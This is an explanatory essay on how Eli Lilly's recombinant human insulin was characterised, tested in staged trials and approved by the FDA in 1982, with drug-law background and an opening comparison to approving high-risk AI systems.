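# The 1982 approval of recombinant insulin and staged evidence as a model for approving high-risk AI systems

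## Insulin, recombinant DNA and American drug law before 1982

Humulin is human insulin made by bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 28 October 1982, making it the first medicine produced with recombinant DNA technology, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Its maker, Eli Lilly, first established in the laboratory what the substance was, then tested it in healthy volunteers and then in people with diabetes. Lilly could not sell it until the FDA had ruled on the results. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence want its riskiest products to go through a similar sequence. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on the details of the insulin case, which are hard to understand without some background on the hormone, the technology and the law.

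### Insulin from slaughterhouses

Insulin is a hormone that the pancreas releases to control blood sugar. People who make too little of it develop diabetes, and many of them need regular injections of it to stay alive. Before the 1920s, according to the FDA's *100 Years of Insulin*, the best therapy was a near-starvation diet, and patients often had to choose between dying of diabetes and dying of hunger. In 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best extracted insulin from the pancreases of dogs at the University of Toronto. The following year, as the FDA's historian, Junod (2007), recounts, they used it to save the life of a 14-year-old boy. The university could not make enough, so in May 1922 it brought in Lilly to help.

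For the next sixty years nearly all insulin came from the pancreases of cattle and pigs, which the meat industry sold as a by-product. Animal insulin works in people because it is almost identical to human insulin, a small protein of 51 amino acids in two linked chains. Pig insulin differs from human insulin by one amino acid and cattle insulin by three. But some patients formed antibodies against animal insulin, and in a significant number the antibodies made the drug less effective. Other pancreatic proteins left in the product could also provoke the immune system. Better purification in the 1970s reduced the problem but required more glands for each unit of insulin.

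The supply of these glands limited insulin production. By 1981, according to the FDA, making enough insulin to treat 750 people for a year, one pound, took 8,000 pounds of glands from 23,500 animals, or about 31 animals per patient. Johnson, Lilly's vice-president of research, wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* that the American supply of glands fell sharply between 1970 and 1975 and stayed low, because it depended on demand for meat rather than for insulin. Meanwhile, the number of Americans using insulin was growing by 5 to 6 per cent a year, fast enough to double in roughly 13 years, while the whole population grew by about 1 per cent a year. Insulin itself contributed to this growth, because diabetics who would once have died in their teens now lived to have children, some of whom inherited the disease.

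The shortage was a forecast, and Lilly had an interest in showing that its product was needed, but the FDA's history describes the same fall in supply and adds that cattle and pork prices swung wildly. Lilly set up committees to look for another source. They considered extracting more insulin from each pancreas, transplanting the cells that make insulin, synthesizing the molecule chemically, and using genetic engineering.

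### Recombinant DNA and the moratorium

A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies the order of amino acids in a protein. Nearly all living things read that code in the same way, so a bacterium that carries a human gene can, in principle, build the human protein. To transfer a gene, biologists cut DNA at particular points with proteins called restriction enzymes. They then use other enzymes to join the cut piece to DNA from a different organism, commonly a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. They put the altered ring into a bacterium, which copies the ring each time it divides. If the gene sits next to the right control signals, the growing colony also makes the protein.

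Johnson dates the cutting and joining of DNA to work that Jackson, Symons and Berg published in 1972, and the first hybrid DNA that worked inside a cell to Cohen, Chang and Boyer in 1973. Lilly then hired Genentech, a new Californian company, to apply the method to insulin. The City of Hope Medical Center synthesised the genes for insulin's two chains. Genentech put them into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, then purified the resulting chains and linked them. The partners announced success on 6 September 1978.

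By then the technique had already alarmed the public, who feared that scientists were making organisms whose capacity for harm nobody could predict or control. Because the experiments used *E. coli*, one specific fear was that an altered strain might escape, settle in the human gut and keep producing whatever its new gene specified. A strain making insulin there could, in the worst case, lower the blood sugar of people who didn't need it. In April 1974 a group of molecular biologists called a halt to some kinds of experiment until an international meeting could consider the danger. About 150 scientists held that meeting in 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines, and agreed that experimenters should use bacteria too weak to colonise a human gut. Lilly later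 went further and grew the two insulin chains in separate fermentations, so that no single escaped bacterium could make the whole hormone.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 ended the moratorium. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a halt, but Junod quotes his later complaint that he "saw no way to decide" whether fly DNA deserved tighter restrictions than yeast or mouse DNA. Johnson objected that the meeting had too few experts on infectious disease and industrial fermentation. He singled out a rule that limited recombinant cultures to 10 litres. The figure reflected what an ordinary laboratory centrifuge could handle, he wrote, and nobody had suggested that a larger vat of a safe organism was more dangerous. Johnson had an obvious interest in raising the limit, but both complaints reflect the fact that the rules had to be written before anyone had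 measured the risk.

The guidelines' 10-litre limit applied only to federally funded research, but Lilly asked for an exception anyway in June 1979. The NIH allowed 150 litres that autumn and 2,000 litres in 1980, based on detailed engineering plans and a visit to the plant. By early 1983 Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon tanks. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. In December 1978 the FDA announced that it intended to propose special regulations for recombinant DNA work, but it never issued them. The FDA therefore reviewed Humulin under the ordinary law on new drugs.

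### What the law asked of a new drug

That law developed in response to failures. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 regulated labels, but only weakly. When the FDA seized Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, the maker persuaded a jury that he sincerely believed in it, so the label did not count as fraudulent. In 1937 a medicine containing the poison diethylene glycol killed 107 people, according to Agres's *100 Years*. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in June 1938. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's legal history, describes the main change, which required manufacturers to prove to the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it.

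Insulin was exempt from this requirement. U.S. Congress (1938) defined a "new drug" as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its labelled use, and exempted drugs already on sale under the old act with the same claims on the label. Lilly had been selling insulin since 1923. Its quality control depended on a private arrangement in which the University of Toronto used its patent to make every licensed manufacturer submit a sample of every batch. The patent was due to expire on 24 December 1941. A bill to replace the arrangement reached Congress on 16 December and became law six days later.

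Under U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1941), no insulin could lawfully be sold until the government had certified the batch for identity, strength, quality and purity, so as to "adequately insure safety and efficacy of use". Certification required testing every lot that left the factory, whereas approval is based on the evidence in a product's file. The tests also required a physical reference standard, and Pink Sheet's *Human Insulin Certification Will Begin Upon Availability of Reference Standard* (1985) reported that in April 1985 the FDA was still waiting for a human insulin standard. Congress ended batch certification of insulin in 1997.

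The third law came after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. An FDA reviewer had held up the American application. Although the disaster concerned safety, Congress's most lasting response concerned effectiveness. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its label claims. It defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. A controlled investigation compares people who take the drug with a suitable group who do not, or who take something else. Without the comparison, an investigator may credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway or that came from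 the patient's expectations.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) illustrates the difference the 1962 law made. Under the 1938 act, the FDA told the maker of Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims for the drug, but still allowed the drug to be sold because the act required evidence only of safety. After 1962, the maker submitted evidence of effectiveness, an expert panel found it insufficient, and the FDA moved to withdraw the drug's approval. The 1962 law also required firms to report adverse reactions to the FDA, an early form of post-market surveillance, which gathers evidence of harm once a product is on sale.

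### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

The sponsor is the firm that runs the tests and is responsible for the product. Before giving an unapproved drug to people in an American trial, it must have an investigational new drug application, or IND, in effect. The IND contains the results of animal and laboratory work, a description of how the sponsor makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. It permits testing in people under that plan, but not ordinary sale.

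Human testing then usually runs through three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. If the results are reassuring, phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the disease to look for a workable dose and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 consists of larger controlled studies in patients, which normally supply the proof of effectiveness. Sponsors use the results of each phase to justify exposing more people in the next, and the FDA can stop a trial that looks too dangerous. After phase 3, the sponsor still needs FDA approval to sell the drug.

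To market a new drug, a sponsor needs an approved new drug application, or NDA. Current law, *21 U.S.C. § 355*, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without one. The application must include full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness, and it also covers manufacturing methods and controls, samples of the drug and the proposed label. Approval allows the sponsor to market the drug for the uses on that label. Lack of substantial evidence is a ground for refusal, and the FDA relied on it in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*.

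The statute says substantial evidence must come from "investigations", and for decades the FDA usually took this to mean two "pivotal" phase 3 trials, the trials an application mainly relies on. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then the FDA's head of biological products and its commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. Confirmatory evidence can be something such as a well-understood biological mechanism or results from similar drugs. Congress had allowed this route since 1997, so the law did not change. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, gives the details of the policy and leaves room for a second trial where, for example, the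 first leaves out age groups who will take the drug. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, which still described it as a draft in early December.

The case for two trials is partly arithmetic. By the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this calculation but reply that sponsors no longer choose blindly which substances to test, and that two badly designed trials prove little. The strength of their answer depends on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. If one trial is required, 90 working drugs and about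 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. If two are required, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The draft guidance acknowledges that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when the prior odds are poor.

The break with past practice is smaller than the announcement suggests. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were already most often based on one study. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque (2026) something similar in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, while Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, objected to making such a policy through a short journal article. But the default determines who has to argue for an exception, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating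 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Anyone who proposes in 2026 that AI firms should meet "the drug standard" ought to say which version they mean.

### High-risk AI systems

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure or misuse could cause serious harm. These systems include medical AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, as well as driverless cars and frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. (The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" for a narrower legal category.) Lilly could draw up a fairly short list of what might be wrong with its insulin: the wrong molecule, a trace of bacterial protein, an immune reaction or a bad dose. The maker of a frontier model usually can't draw up such a list. The model's behaviour comes from training, which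 adjusts a vast number of internal values until the outputs score well, rather than from code written line by line, and engineers learn how it behaves largely by trying it. Users can then ask it for almost anything, connect it to other software, or deliberately try to make it misbehave. A driverless car has a narrower job, but on public streets it will eventually encounter something its designers never thought to test.

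## Establishing that the bacterial product was human insulin

Lilly's insulin might have been the wrong molecule or contained traces of bacterial protein, and either fault would have been hard to find by treating patients. Pig insulin lowers blood sugar much as human insulin does, so a trial that measured blood sugar could not have shown which one the bacteria were making. A contaminant that harmed one patient in a thousand would probably have gone unnoticed in a trial of a few hundred. Lilly therefore needed characterisation, meaning laboratory proof of what a product is and what impurities it contains. It needed much of that proof before the first injection and had to repeat the key tests on every batch.

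### Making two chains and joining them

Insulin consists of an A chain of 21 amino acids and a B chain of 30. Lilly made them in separate cultures of *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain. Bacterial enzymes tend to destroy short foreign proteins, so Genentech had attached the gene for each chain to the gene for a large protein that the bacterium makes anyway. *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin*, a 1993 paper by the Lilly scientists Chance and Frank, describes the combined protein as about 1,000 amino acids of this carrier protein, followed by a single methionine and the insulin chain. Lilly then added cyanogen bromide, a chemical that cuts proteins at methionine. Human insulin contains no methionine, so the chain came away whole. Insulin made up only 2 or 3 per cent of each combined protein, and Lilly later got better yields from a system with a carrier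 of 190 amino acids.

After purifying the chains, Lilly had to join them correctly. Insulin has six cysteines, amino acids whose sulphur atoms bond in pairs. Two of the resulting disulfide bonds hold the chains together, and the third makes a loop in the A chain. The cysteines can pair in 15 ways (5 × 3 × 1), only one of which gives insulin.

Lilly chose this route partly because it already had the two genes and knew the joining chemistry. Chance and Frank also mention an "added safeguard" in case the bacteria escaped, since neither chain lowers blood sugar by itself. The strain was another safeguard because, as Junod notes, its nutrient needs were too specific for it to survive outside the laboratory.

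### Testing the molecule

The pancreas first builds one long chain, proinsulin, which folds into shape before enzymes cut out the middle. Lilly instead joined separate chains that had skipped this stage and might, in principle, have come together slightly wrong. *Immunologic potency of recombined A- and B-chains* (1981) addressed this worry with experiments in which insulin made from the bacterial chains bound to receptors on red blood cells and reacted with antibodies just as pancreatic human insulin did.

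According to Johnson, Lilly used 12 different tests to establish that its biosynthetic human insulin (BHI) was human insulin. The most discriminating was high-performance liquid chromatography, which pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column so that different molecules emerge at different times. Lilly's version could separate insulins that differed by one amino acid, such as pig and human. BHI and pancreatic human insulin gave matching traces, and so did a mixture of the two. The mixture was the stricter test because a small difference between separate runs might come from the equipment, while two different substances in the same run should show up as two peaks. The result ruled out pig insulin and probably most errors of a single amino acid, though two different molecules can travel through the column at the same speed.

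A second test broke the protein down and counted its amino acids. It found 0.97 units of alanine in BHI and 0.99 in pancreatic human insulin, where pig insulin would have given about two. Some counts were well off. Isoleucine, for example, read about 1.6 or 1.7 in both samples, although insulin contains two. But the errors were nearly the same in both, so comparing BHI with real human insulin was more informative than comparing it with the expected counts. Counting could rule out a missing or substituted amino acid, but it couldn't detect the right amino acids in the wrong order. Chance and Frank's longer list of 19 tests includes sequencing, which checks the order.

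Neither test provides much evidence about the disulfide bonds, so Lilly checked those by peptide mapping. It cut the insulin at five known places with a bacterial enzyme and identified the fragments by chromatography. Fragments that share a disulfide bond stay attached, so a wrongly joined molecule would give a different set. Lilly found the expected set and no fragments from any other protein.

X-ray crystallography, which works out the arrangement of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays, confirmed the bacterial product's three-dimensional structure. It could rule out a misfolded product, but it could easily miss a small number of abnormal molecules because it averages over the whole crystal.

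The remaining tests measured biological activity. In one, BHI had to bind to insulin receptors. In another, it had to lower blood glucose in rabbits, of which Lilly used 144. These tests ruled out an inactive or weak product, but the rabbit test is crude, since animal insulin would pass it too. Johnson thought chromatography measured potency more precisely, although most regulators still emphasised the rabbit test.

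He put particular weight on the agreement between chromatography, receptor binding and antibody binding. That seems right, because the three depend on different properties of the molecule, so a different molecule that passed one test would probably fail another. Most of the published evidence came from Lilly, which had a strong interest in finding a match, but from the summer of 1980 it also supplied BHI to many other laboratories for their own experiments.

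### Looking for traces of the bacterium

The main new hazard was contamination from bacterial production. Animal insulin had always contained contaminants, because the cells that make insulin account for less than 1 per cent of the pancreas. In Lilly's tanks nearly every cell made the desired protein, but the product might contain bacterial proteins, bacterial DNA or endotoxin, a component of the bacterial wall that causes fever. Viruses that infect bacteria could also get into a tank, so Lilly monitored for them and stopped any fermentation they contaminated.

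Lilly tested for fever-causing material by injecting rabbits and by using an extract of horseshoe crab blood, which reacts to endotoxin. Both tests are useful, but some drugs pass both and still cause fever in people, as the FDA warned in its 1985 advice to makers of recombinant products, *Points to Consider in the Production and Testing of New Drugs*.

Bacterial proteins were harder to deal with. People with diabetes may inject insulin every day for decades, so even a trace of foreign protein might eventually provoke an immune reaction. The FDA pointed out that even if chemical tests showed a product to be 99 per cent pure, the last 1 per cent could still need special attention. An unknown protein is also hard to find in a sample that is almost entirely insulin.

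Lilly tested for bacterial impurities by making a "blank" batch without insulin. It removed the insulin sequence from the production plasmid, grew the altered bacteria on a large scale, and put the harvest through the usual purification and joining steps. Whatever came out was essentially what the real process failed to remove. Johnson reports that only small quantities of bacterial protein remained. This material provoked antibodies only when the experimenters mixed it with complete Freund's adjuvant, an additive that strongly stimulates the immune system.

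The experiment is clever because it doesn't require knowing in advance which bacterial proteins to look for. It assumes that bacteria make the same other proteins with or without the insulin sequence, which may not be quite true. Lilly also developed an antibody-based test for *E. coli* proteins in the insulin itself. Such a test can find only the proteins its antibodies recognise, a limit the FDA mentioned in its 1985 advice.

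The last check was in patients. Most people already have some antibodies to *E. coli*, which lives in the gut, so researchers had to look for a change in those antibodies. By early 1983, Johnson reported no change in patients who had used BHI for more than a year. Chance and Frank later gave much larger figures: 18,500 serum samples from about 3,400 patients, of whom 1,270 had used Humulin for more than a year and 800 for at least two. They found no definable antibody response to *E. coli* proteins. Separately, Fineberg, Galloway and colleagues (1983) investigated antibodies to the insulin itself in *Immunogenicity of Recombinant DNA Human Insulin*.

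A null result in 3,400 people is strong evidence against a common problem. But by the usual rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,100, or some 1,800 of the two million people who were using Humulin by 1993. For the patients with two years of exposure, the upper limit is higher, at about 1 in 270. Some of this evidence also came too late for the original application, which Lilly submitted 22 months after the first human injection, before anyone had used BHI for two years.

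### From nanograms to 40,000-litre tanks

These tests used up insulin, and at first there was hardly any. The first successful preparation, on 24 August 1978, yielded about 20 nanograms (billionths of a gram). By the summer of 1979, Genentech and Lilly had run enough 10-litre fermentations to collect a few milligrams and show that the product worked in rabbits. The NIH's limit on culture size therefore restricted how thoroughly anyone could test the drug.

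Lilly progressed quickly once the NIH allowed 150-litre cultures, and by 7 December 1979 it had crystals from its first sizeable batch. In April 1980 it obtained 605 milligrams of insulin for laboratory and toxicity studies, about 30 million times the original yield. The following month a team in England obtained 753 milligrams for the first studies in people. After moving up to 2,000 litres, Lilly completed its first 40,000-litre fermentation on 9 July 1981.

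The NIH made these exceptions on the advice of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee had consisted of 11 scientists until December 1978, when the government added 14 members who were not scientists. Federal workplace safety specialists inspected Lilly's laboratories separately. Both groups focused on what might escape from the tank and left the quality of the insulin to the FDA.

Because production was scaled up gradually, the insulin first tested in people might have differed from the insulin later sold. The first volunteers received their injections in July 1980, a year before the first 40,000-litre run, so their insulin came from much smaller equipment than the commercial product would. Growing bacteria in a bigger tank, for more generations, might favour mutants that make a slightly different protein. Lilly's laboratory tests could also show whether the insulin from the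 big tanks matched what people had already received. In 1985 the FDA advised makers of recombinant drugs to check the inserted gene's sequence after full-scale production, at least once for each frozen stock of cells from which they started their cultures.

### Why the FDA required a full application

By May 1982 Lilly had good evidence that its product was human insulin, a hormone that nearly everyone's body makes. The FDA still classified it as a new molecular entity and required a complete new drug application, with clinical trials. Junod describes this as a deliberately conservative response to public and medical fears about recombinant DNA. Many officials in the reviewing division expected to accept shorter applications once it became clear that the technology carried no special risks.

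Besides fear, there were technical reasons for requiring new applications for recombinant products. Many people had questioned the need for them when the product was identical to an existing one. The FDA replied, in its section of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), that recombinant production might change a protein's structure, yield a mixture of slightly different molecules or introduce new contaminants. The first recombinant human growth hormone, for instance, had an extra amino acid at one end.

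The same reasoning applied when Lilly changed its process. Bacteria now made human proinsulin in one piece, which Lilly let fold before using enzymes to cut out the connecting section, much as the pancreas does. This took fewer steps than joining separate chains and was meant to produce the same insulin. But it could leave behind uncut or partly cut proinsulin, the connecting section, or some of the cutting enzyme. Lilly repeated its identity tests on insulin made this way, and the FDA approved it on 10 April 1986.

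The change also removed part of the original safeguard, because proinsulin has weak insulin-like activity. By then Lilly had several years of experience with large tanks, and regulators were much less worried about bacteria escaping.

### Product or process

The FDA said that it would judge products on their merits and "not on a priori assumptions about certain processes", yet it asked for new applications for most products made with recombinant DNA technology.

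Miller (2024), who led the FDA's medical review of Humulin, argues in *The Anniversary of FDA's Landmark Approval of Genetically Engineered Human Insulin* for judging a drug by what it contains. He recalls that the agency saw recombinant DNA as a refinement of familiar ways of making drugs and decided that it needed no new system of regulation. On this view, if two vials contain the same thing, it is hard to see why one should need a new set of trials.

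Calling two products "the same" means only that no test has found a difference between them. The old growth hormone, which came from human pituitary glands, mostly removed from corpses, is an example. *Immunogenicity of Biotherapeutics*, a review, reports that half of the children who received the first clinical-grade version developed immune reactions, and links the reactions to clumped molecules, which made up 40 to 70 per cent of the product. In early 1985 the FDA received three reports of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in young people who had taken pituitary growth hormone. An infectious protein from the corpses had contaminated it. The FDA had the product withdrawn and quickly approved the recombinant version.

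Both sides can cite this case. The traditional process was the deadly one, which counts against singling out recombinant DNA for suspicion. But the contaminant came from the process, and someone who examined only the hormone would have missed it. The most defensible position is probably that regulators should use the process to decide what to look for in the product, but not treat it as a hazard in itself. The FDA did roughly this with Humulin, though this position doesn't explain why the agency was more lenient with animal drugs. A firm that switched its own approved animal drug to recombinant production could usually file only a supplement to the old application if the substance was virtually identical.

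Judging the final product also does nothing to prevent harm that occurs before the product exists. Fogleman, in *Regulating Science*, objected that the American framework applied laws written for finished products to laboratory research, and proposed separate rules for each. The NIH did supervise Lilly's fermentation tanks, but only because Lilly volunteered for that oversight.

Regulators have since relied more on characterisation, but they still consider how a firm makes its product. In 1996, the FDA stopped requiring a separate factory licence for many recombinant medicines, according to its *Guidance for Industry for the Submission of Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information*. Yet *Anti-Insulin Antibodies and Adverse Events with Biosimilar Insulin Lispro* reports that in 2018 regulators still generally wanted year-long studies of immune reactions to copies of existing insulins,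 partly because such reactions can reveal impurities left over from manufacturing. The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for drugs, adopted a similar compromise in *Insulin Human*. It defined human insulin the same way whether the maker used microbes or chemically altered pig insulin, but limited leftover proinsulin in the pig version and host-cell proteins in the microbial one.

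## The clinical trials and the FDA's review of Humulin

Laboratory tests had established what was in Lilly's vials, but not how people would respond to an injection of it. The first volunteers received BHI on 15 July 1980 at Guy's Hospital in London. Because the trial was in Britain, it did not need an American IND. Chance and Frank reproduce a photograph of the eight men who took the first injections. Some of them seem to have been close to the product. Two, Alan Glynne and Richard Marsden, appear to have co-written the resulting paper, and a third, Brian Swann, later worked at Lilly's British research centre.

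### Healthy men in London

The results appeared in *The Lancet* on 23 August, less than six weeks after the first injection. In *Human insulin produced by recombinant DNA technology*, Keen, Glynne and colleagues (1980) compared BHI with highly purified pork insulin in three small experiments. They first injected both insulins into the skin of five men at a wide range of concentrations and found no local reactions over 48 hours. They then gave six men a low and a high dose of each insulin under the skin, which is how patients usually take it, and measured how far blood glucose fell. Finally, they infused each insulin into the veins of six more men for an hour, at a low and a high concentration.

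The two insulins lowered glucose by similar amounts. Human insulin was "perhaps slightly more potent" than pork insulin at the low dose and slightly less potent at the high dose. The infusions showed the same trend. Keen and colleagues concluded that BHI seemed safe and effective, but that its dose-response relationship, the way its effect grows with the dose, might differ from that of pork insulin.

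The same pattern in two experiments is a little less likely to be chance, but six men is a very small sample. The difference was still worth pursuing because patients measure insulin in units and would expect to replace one unit of pork insulin with one unit of the new product. If the new insulin were noticeably stronger at some doses, people who switched could develop dangerously low blood sugar.

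The evidence on safety was even weaker. If 45 per cent of all people would react to BHI in a skin test, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance (0.55⁵) that none of five men would react. The experiment could therefore rule out that most people would react, but not that a large minority would. "Effective" could only mean that BHI lowered blood sugar in men who didn't have diabetes.

This was enough to justify giving BHI to a few patients under close supervision, starting from the doses of animal insulin they already took. Lilly took this step almost immediately. According to Chance and Frank's chronology, both healthy and diabetic subjects received BHI in Austria, Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom in July and August 1980, so some patients may have had it before the London paper was published. The American trials came last, according to Johnson.

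### Potency and timing

Researchers soon tested the possible difference in potency with a better method, the glucose clamp. When insulin lowers someone's blood sugar, the body releases other hormones that raise it again, which distorts the measurement. The clamp avoids this by using a machine that infuses insulin at a fixed rate and adds just enough glucose to hold blood sugar steady. Stronger insulin requires more glucose.

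Massi-Benedetti, Burrin and colleagues (1981), in *A comparative study of the activity of biosynthetic human insulin*, used the clamp on healthy volunteers, infusing insulin at three rates for two hours each. The rates ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 units an hour for a 70-kilogram adult. They found no significant difference between BHI and pork insulin in the glucose required at any rate, and blood levels of insulin were the same. The volunteers' own insulin production appeared to fall with both products, so it probably didn't distort the comparison. Massi-Benedetti and colleagues called the two insulins' activity "identical", which is a bit stronger than a failure to find a difference allows. Still, the result made the small discrepancy Keen and colleagues had found look less worrying.

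In *Clinical pharmacologic studies with human insulin (recombinant DNA)*, Galloway, Root and colleagues (1982) gave healthy, fasting subjects biosynthetic human insulin (BHI) or purified pork insulin. The two produced the same blood levels when injected into a vein. BHI occasionally reached a higher peak when injected under the skin, although the total amount absorbed was essentially the same.

Galloway and colleagues also tested NPH insulin, a slow-acting form in which a fish protein called protamine delays absorption. The human version gave slightly higher blood levels than the pork version after four hours. Results with mixtures of fast and slow insulin suggested that protamine binds human insulin less tightly. They judged all these differences minimal.

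At Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, Kruger, Whitehouse and colleagues (1983), in *Experience with Biosynthetic Human Insulin in Diabetes*, found that NPH made from biosynthetic human insulin (BHI) worked sooner than expected in some patients, whose blood sugar fell too low in mid-morning or just before lunch. These patients sometimes needed a second daily injection to keep their blood sugar normal until the next breakfast. Most patients had no such trouble, and Kruger and colleagues thought the problem was probably due to the proportion of protamine in the product rather than the insulin itself.

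### From small studies to large ones

Investigators met in Athens in September 1980 to compare their early results. The papers that passed peer review appeared in the March-April 1981 issue of *Diabetes Care*, eight months after the first injection. Skyler writes in *Human Insulin After 10 Years* that these studies gave the scientific basis for large trials. The claim is reasonable, although Skyler co-edited the 1981 collection and Lilly sponsored the later one in which the claim appeared. By early 1981 researchers knew roughly how strong BHI was and how fast it acted, and that it caused no obvious immediate harm, but they did not know what happened to people who took it every day for months.

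Some of the patient studies were still small. A common design was the crossover, in which each patient takes both insulins in turn and so serves as their own comparison. In *The therapeutic efficacy of human insulin (recombinant DNA)* (1982), seven men with insulin-dependent diabetes received intensive treatment for two consecutive weeks, one on each insulin, in random order. A crossover needs fewer people because it removes the large differences between patients from the comparison, but a week is too short for most immune reactions to develop. According to Kruger and colleagues, the double-blind crossovers, in which neither patient nor doctor knew which insulin was in use, showed only subtle differences in blood glucose.

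Schlüter and Kerp (1982) detected no difference between pork and human insulin in patients with type II diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin. They also reported using human insulin safely and successfully.

The two main American studies had different purposes. The "transfer" study took people already on animal insulin and switched some of them to BHI, because millions of patients would face the same change if the product succeeded. The "new patient" study took people who had never used insulin. They had no antibodies from earlier treatment, so any that appeared would be a response to BHI.

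Nobody in either study received a placebo, because withholding insulin from people who depend on it would kill some of them. The practical comparison was with animal insulin. Such a trial can show that a new product is about as good as the old one, but the evidence that the old one works comes from sixty years of experience.

### The transfer study

Junod describes the transfer study from Lilly's application, a double-blind trial of 243 patients who had been using either purified pork insulin or a beef-pork mixture. Investigators observed them for a month to establish a baseline, then switched 121 of them to biosynthetic human insulin (BHI) and followed them for three months.

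The trial measured, among other outcomes, the daily dose of insulin and how well each patient's diabetes was controlled. After three months the BHI patients were taking the same total daily dose as at the start. Their control slipped slightly in the first month, then returned to "Very Good" or "Good" in the second and third.

The slight loss of control could have come from BHI's quicker action. A patient whose insulin peaks earlier may need to eat or inject at different times, and might take a few weeks to adjust without changing the total dose. But control may also slip when someone joins a trial and starts a new routine, whichever insulin they use. Results from the 122 patients who did not move to BHI would help separate these explanations, but Junod gives no figures for them. The ratings are also coarse, so a patient could get somewhat worse and still count as "Good".

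Even so, this trial came closest to the controlled investigation that the 1962 law required. It supported letting patients switch at their existing dose if someone watched their blood sugar closely in the first weeks. It was much less able to detect rare harms. By the usual rule of thumb, a reaction that none of the 121 patients had could still affect 1 patient in 40. Doses and ratings of control might also have failed to reveal a change in how patients felt as their blood sugar dropped, which later became the main complaint about human insulin.

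### Patients new to insulin

The Detroit group was one site in the new-patient study and began recruiting in 1981. Its 30 patients were aged 21 to 85, and 27 of them had type II diabetes. Their fasting blood glucose averaged 363 milligrams per decilitre before treatment. Six months later it averaged 161 in the 26 patients measured. Glycosylated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, fell from 15.2 to 9.5 per cent, slightly above the hospital's normal range of 6.0 to 8.8.

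Four patients left the study. Two received animal insulin by mistake, one stopped because of low blood sugar, and one died of natural causes.

These are large improvements, but the study was open-label, so everyone knew which drug patients were taking, and the Detroit site had no comparison group. Kruger and colleagues credited the improvement to diet and BHI together. Pork insulin would presumably have helped patients this ill about as much. Their conclusion that BHI was comparable to purified pork insulin therefore depended on other trials and on their earlier experience with animal insulin. The study was better suited to checking for contamination and immune reactions. Antibodies to *E. coli* proteins did not change over six months, in line with the purity tests, and no patient developed a clinical allergy to insulin.

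### Antibodies, by previous treatment

Human insulin still provoked some antibodies, although many people had hoped it would provoke none, since the body doesn't normally attack its own hormone. The results depended heavily on what patients had used before.

Researchers measured antibodies in two ways. "Bound insulin" is the amount of insulin in a patient's blood that is attached to antibodies. "Species-specific binding" is the share of labelled human, pork or beef insulin that the patient's serum captures in a test tube. The two measures usually rise and fall together.

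Patients who had used beef-pork insulin improved the most. Johnson reports that in the double-blind transfer studies their bound insulin fell by 70 per cent from baseline. At six months, their binding of human, pork and beef insulin had dropped by 61, 58 and 57 per cent. Beef insulin provokes the immune system more than pork insulin does, so stopping it probably explains a good part of the improvement. Kruger and colleagues mention that antibodies also fell in people who switched from the beef-pork mixture to purified pork insulin.

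Patients who had used pork insulin provide a better test of whether the human molecule itself helped. Bound insulin fell by 51 per cent in those who switched to BHI and by 30 per cent in those who stayed on pork insulin. Without the second group, an investigator would have credited BHI with the whole 51 per cent drop. If both groups started at the same level, the BHI patients ended up with about 30 per cent less bound insulin than the others (49 against 70 per cent of the starting level).

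But the second measure did not show this advantage. Binding of human and beef insulin fell equally in both groups, and binding of pork insulin stayed constant in both.

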